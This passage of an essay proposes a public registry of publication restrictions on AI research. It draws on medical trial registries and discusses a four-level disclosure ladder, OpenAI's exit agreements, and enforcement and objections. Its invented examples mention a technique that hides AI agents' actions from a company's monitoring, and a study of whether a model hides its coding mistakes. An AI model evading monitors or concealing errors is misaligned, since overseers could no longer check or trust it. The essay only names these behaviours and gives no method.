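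Patel describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all parties would gain by cooperating but each does better by not cooperating. Sponsors all benefit from seeing each other's results, but each can avoid the trouble of reporting its own. Without enforcement, a sponsor that complies bears the burden of reporting while its competitors read its data.

This also affects the restriction entries, because a sponsor that never submits results never fills in the field. The 81% rate in 2009 covered only trials with results on the register, so the sponsors most determined to avoid disclosure could be missing. An AI registry would do better to ask for a short entry when the parties sign the agreement. Compliance with some simpler duties under the American law, such as registering on time and keeping records up to date, has ranged from 66% to 99%.

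### A disclosure ladder for AI research

A dedicated registry of publication restrictions in AI research may already exist, perhaps inside a single organisation. Three other kinds of effort would each serve part of the same purpose.

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University made the most detailed proposal in July 2026, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. He wants researchers to release their evidence as fully as they safely can and to record what they withhold. His disclosure ladder has four levels. The right-hand column applies them to an invented paper on a technique that stops a company's monitoring from detecting what its AI agents do.

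| Level | What researchers release | For the invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, tests, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties | Everything, including working examples of the trick |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without the details that would help people misuse it, and with a logged reason for the cuts | The paper and the results, without the prompts that make the trick work |
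| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who agree to handle it responsibly | The prompts, to two laboratories that repeat the experiment |
| L3, delayed release | The study's existence and the reason for withholding it now, and the material later | A notice now, and the paper once the company has fixed its monitoring |

Researchers at L2 may show outsiders more than at L1, though to fewer people, so a higher level doesn't simply mean less openness. L3 is closest to a registry entry, since the public learns about a study that isn't yet available.

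A committee would decide on each restriction and sign a form with five parts: who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether cuts or controlled access would reduce it, which level of restriction applies, and when to review the decision. A missing part would be a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would record the level, the kinds of material withheld, the reason, the review date and the committee members' names. Anyone could challenge a restriction as too broad or out of date, and a second committee with at least half new members would review the challenge.

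The review date is the most useful part. In 65 cases, sponsors of medical trials set no time limit on the wait for combined results. They might have set one if they had been required to give a review date.

But the log is designed more for researchers who decide to withhold something than for those whom a company stops from publishing. Navaie says the ladder covers commercial confidentiality as well as information hazards, yet the committee's form begins with a threat from misuse. A company that blocks a paper because the results are embarrassing has no such threat to describe. The log also has no field for the contract that allowed the company to block the paper, and no level for a study that will never be published.

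Navaie describes his code as a proposal and says its scoring method seems workable, but he has not tested whether adopting the code improves research. In a pilot, he scored ten papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue acceptable goals. One met his standard for transparency, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. He scored the papers alone, and ten are too few to show much about the field.

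### The list of former OpenAI employees

In 2024, after the public learned of OpenAI's exit agreements, people on an online forum listed former employees who might still be bound not to criticise the company. They relied on former employees who were not bound to say so, which made the silence of others more noticeable. At least 12 people on the list worked on AI policy and 6 on safety evaluations, jobs in which a hidden duty not to criticise OpenAI would matter.

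The idea resembles a warrant canary, a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for data. If a demand arrives, the company takes the notice down, and readers can infer why. Canaries are supposed to work because the US government has much less power to make someone lie than to make them keep quiet.

A commenter objected that this reasoning may not apply to private contracts, which can require people to say things. If a contract required former employees to say they were free to speak, their statements would be worthless. The commenter had found no rule against such a term, though a court might refuse to enforce it as unfair or against public policy. He thought the list would work anyway, because he could hardly imagine OpenAI suing someone for failing to volunteer a false statement. That seems right, and a company caught requiring false statements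 would suffer far more than one caught requiring silence.

The larger problem was that people who were free to criticize OpenAI had many reasons to say nothing. One former employee received an email releasing him from the ban on criticism but noticed that he still wasn't allowed to mention the agreement, so he had to ask OpenAI's permission before saying he had been released. Kelsey Piper of Vox was confident that OpenAI had released most people, and said the great majority had made no public comment.

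Suppose 10 of 100 former employees are still bound by a publication restriction. If 18 of the 90 who are free say so, 82 people are silent and only 12% of them are bound. If 81 say so, 19 are silent and 53% of them are bound. Readers can learn something from silence only when nearly everyone who is free says so, which is a strong reason for a registry to require an entry from researchers with no restriction.

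The list also covered only non-disparagement clauses. A former employee with ties to METR wrote that confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power over colleagues and collaborators discouraged criticism more than these clauses did. Someone could have truthfully said they were free to criticise OpenAI while being unable to publish anything they had learned at work.

### Transparency indexes

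Transparency indexes, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compare companies on how much they disclose about their models and practices. *Epistemic Norms* groups that index with standards that apply to organisations, deployments or model reports. It is unclear whether any index scores companies on the publication terms they give outside researchers.

An index could easily record whether a company publishes its standard evaluation contract, whether it claims a right to approve reports, and how many studies it delayed or blocked in the past year. But a score for each company would hide a lot, because one company's terms can vary widely with the subject of the research, as Anthropic's do. Readers judging a particular paper need to know the terms that applied to that study.

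### A sample entry

The entry below is for an invented study. Tarn Evaluations, a nonprofit, tests an unreleased model that belongs to a company called Larch AI.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Study | Whether the model hides its mistakes when it writes software |
| Parties | Tarn Evaluations (author) and Larch AI (owner of the model) |
| Agreement | Evaluation contract and confidentiality agreement, signed 1 March 2027 |
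| Kind of restriction | Review period and redaction, with no approval right |
| Length of review | 30 days from receipt of the draft, with one possible extension of 14 days |
| What the company may remove | Customer data, model architecture and details of unfixed security flaws |
| Can the study's own findings be confidential? | No |
| Reason | Privacy, trade secrets and security |
| Used? | Yes. Larch AI requested two cuts on 2 July 2027. Tarn made one, and the other was outside the permitted list |
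| Effect on conclusions | None, according to Tarn |
| End date | 1 March 2029 for architecture, and release of a fix for security flaws |
| Status | Tarn published the report on 9 July 2027 |
| Checked by | Larch AI confirmed the terms on 10 March 2027 |

Tarn would fill this in over several months, entering the subject, parties and terms within two weeks of signing, before it has any results. When it sends Larch AI the draft on 7 June, it would add that date, so that readers know the review should end by 7 July. It would complete the rest when it publishes the report or abandons it. If no report had appeared a year after the signing, the registry's staff could mark the entry as overdue and ask why.

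The first filing matters most because it is made before either side knows whether the findings will be embarrassing. If Tarn registered only finished studies, it could leave out those that went badly, and Larch AI could make silence a condition of settling a dispute.

If the answer to the question about the study's own findings were yes, readers would know that the restriction was close to a veto, even if the "kind of restriction" field mentioned only redaction.

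The registry has a separate "Used?" field because companies don't always exercise the rights in their contracts. It could also invite authors to report findings that they dropped before the company asked them to, but few would do so.

Suppose Larch AI had an approval right and refused to let Tarn publish. The entry would give the date of the refusal and the company's reason, but not the findings. Readers would know that someone had studied whether the model hides its mistakes and that Larch AI had stopped the report. Some would assume, perhaps unfairly, that the company was hiding bad results. The company could respond by publishing a summary or letting a third party confirm that its reason was genuine.

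### Who could run and enforce it

One organisation can keep a registry while others enforce its use. The National Library of Medicine keeps ClinicalTrials.gov, while journal editors, funders and regulators have all pressed researchers to use it. A library or university could host an AI registry, provided it doesn't depend on money from AI companies.

| Who enforces it | What they could withhold | Whom they would miss |
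|---|---|---|
| Funders | Grant money | Company staff, and evaluators who don't need grants |
| Journals and conferences | A place to publish | Authors of studies that never reach them, and groups that post reports on their own websites |
| Evaluators' associations | Membership | Evaluators who don't join, academics and company staff |
| Governments | Public contracts, or permission to operate, if a law provides for it | People in other countries, and perhaps the government's own researchers |

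Journals have the best record of getting researchers to register. In 2005, leading medical editors began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered at the start. The number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 that May to 22,714 by October. AI conferences could similarly require authors to enter a registry number on the submission form or declare that no restriction applies. Navaie suggests using conferences to enforce the rules he proposes, because no laboratory gains an advantage by ignoring a requirement that applies to every author.

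Funders can act earlier, when they make an award, and so catch studies that nobody publishes. But they may be reluctant to punish the scientists they support. NIH-funded researchers had a worse record of posting results than companies, despite the threat to their grants.

An evaluators' association could probably start a registry soonest. Its members already sign the contracts that contain publication restrictions, and many want more openness about terms. The AI Evaluator Forum could ask every member to register each evaluation, including those without publication restrictions. But losing membership is a weak threat, and a company that disliked the rule could hire an evaluator who hadn't joined.

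Only governments could require entries from a company's own researchers, who often have the least freedom. They could also make registration a condition of selling AI systems to public bodies, as *Epistemic Norms* suggests for its wider set of research standards. But a government would be a poor judge of its own restrictions, because an official who had decided to withhold a report, as NIST reportedly did in 2024, would probably not want to register it.

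A simpler alternative to a registry is for researchers to disclose restrictions in their own documents. Researchers who follow SPIRIT, a guideline for clinical trial protocols, state their plans for communicating the results, "including any publication restrictions". AI researchers could include the same statement in their grant applications and preregistrations (research plans filed before starting work). This would take almost no effort, but readers would have to find each document, and many would be private. If a conference and a funder used the same form, they could later combine their records into a registry.

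### Objections

An entry in a public registry could itself reveal a hazard. If a biosecurity laboratory registered a restricted study called "A simple way to make toxin X with a public chatbot", an attacker would learn from the title that such a method exists. An entry could also reveal a commercial secret, such as an unreleased model or a partnership between two companies.

Broad descriptions would solve most of this. The laboratory could register "misuse of language models in biology", and Tarn could leave out the model's name until its release. Some entries would still need to be secret for a while. American rules for medical trials allow this. Sponsors of certain trials of unapproved medical devices must register them, but the public normally can't see the entry until regulators approve or clear the device. COGR at one point counted 245,188 registered studies, plus 726 device trials that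 qualified for this delay.

An AI registry could keep sealed entries in the same way and publish how many there are. If one company's count jumped from 3 to 60, outsiders would at least know to ask why. The medical rules also let sponsors apply for a waiver to omit parts of a results record in extraordinary circumstances, to protect public health or national security. When officials grant a waiver, they must note it in the public record and inform Congress within 30 days, according to eCFR. The same requirements would be a good safeguard for AI, because a company might otherwise seal every entry it found awkward.

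Some companies would probably refuse at first to work with researchers who register their contracts, especially if only a few evaluators insisted on it. But registration is a smaller concession than most of the evaluators' other demands, since a company can keep its veto if it discloses it. A company that refused even this would have to explain to its partners why the veto's existence needs to be secret. The contract has to include the right to register from the start, because a confidentiality agreement could otherwise forbid the researcher to mention the terms.

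Standard wording is a harder problem, as ClinicalTrials.gov shows. A company could write "the company may review publications to protect confidential information" in every entry, whether it has ten days or two years to review them and whether its comments are advisory or binding. A free-text box of 500 characters seems to encourage vague answers. Closed questions, such as "Can the author publish if the company objects?", would help, as would uploading the clause itself with prices and names removed.

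Even accurate wording would miss some differences in practice. Two universities might register identical 30-day reviews with the same company, even though one depends on the company for half its research budget and the other has no other ties to it. The registry could show such differences by recording the size of the funding in broad bands.

The most serious danger is that readers would treat a study without an entry as free of restrictions. They might then trust a paper with a hidden veto more than one with a registered short review. In the medical audit by Kasenda and colleagues, most of the papers that suggested their authors were free to publish came from restricted trials.

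The registry should therefore keep "no restriction" separate from "no entry", and require authors to sign any statement of "no restriction". Random checks could deter false statements. Navaie proposes similar spot checks of research materials, chosen at random so that authors can't predict them. An auditor bound by confidentiality could ask to see the contracts behind a random tenth of the "no restriction" entries. A laboratory with one false entry would then have a 10% chance of being caught, and a laboratory with ten false entries would have a 65% chance.

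Those checks would not find studies that nobody registered. The registry would depend on people who know about these studies, such as co-authors, funders or former employees, and some of them will have signed agreements not to talk. A rule that publication restrictions are enforceable only if the parties have registered them would give companies a reason to make sure they were registered. Only a legislature could impose such a rule on everyone, but universities and evaluators could write it into their own contracts now.
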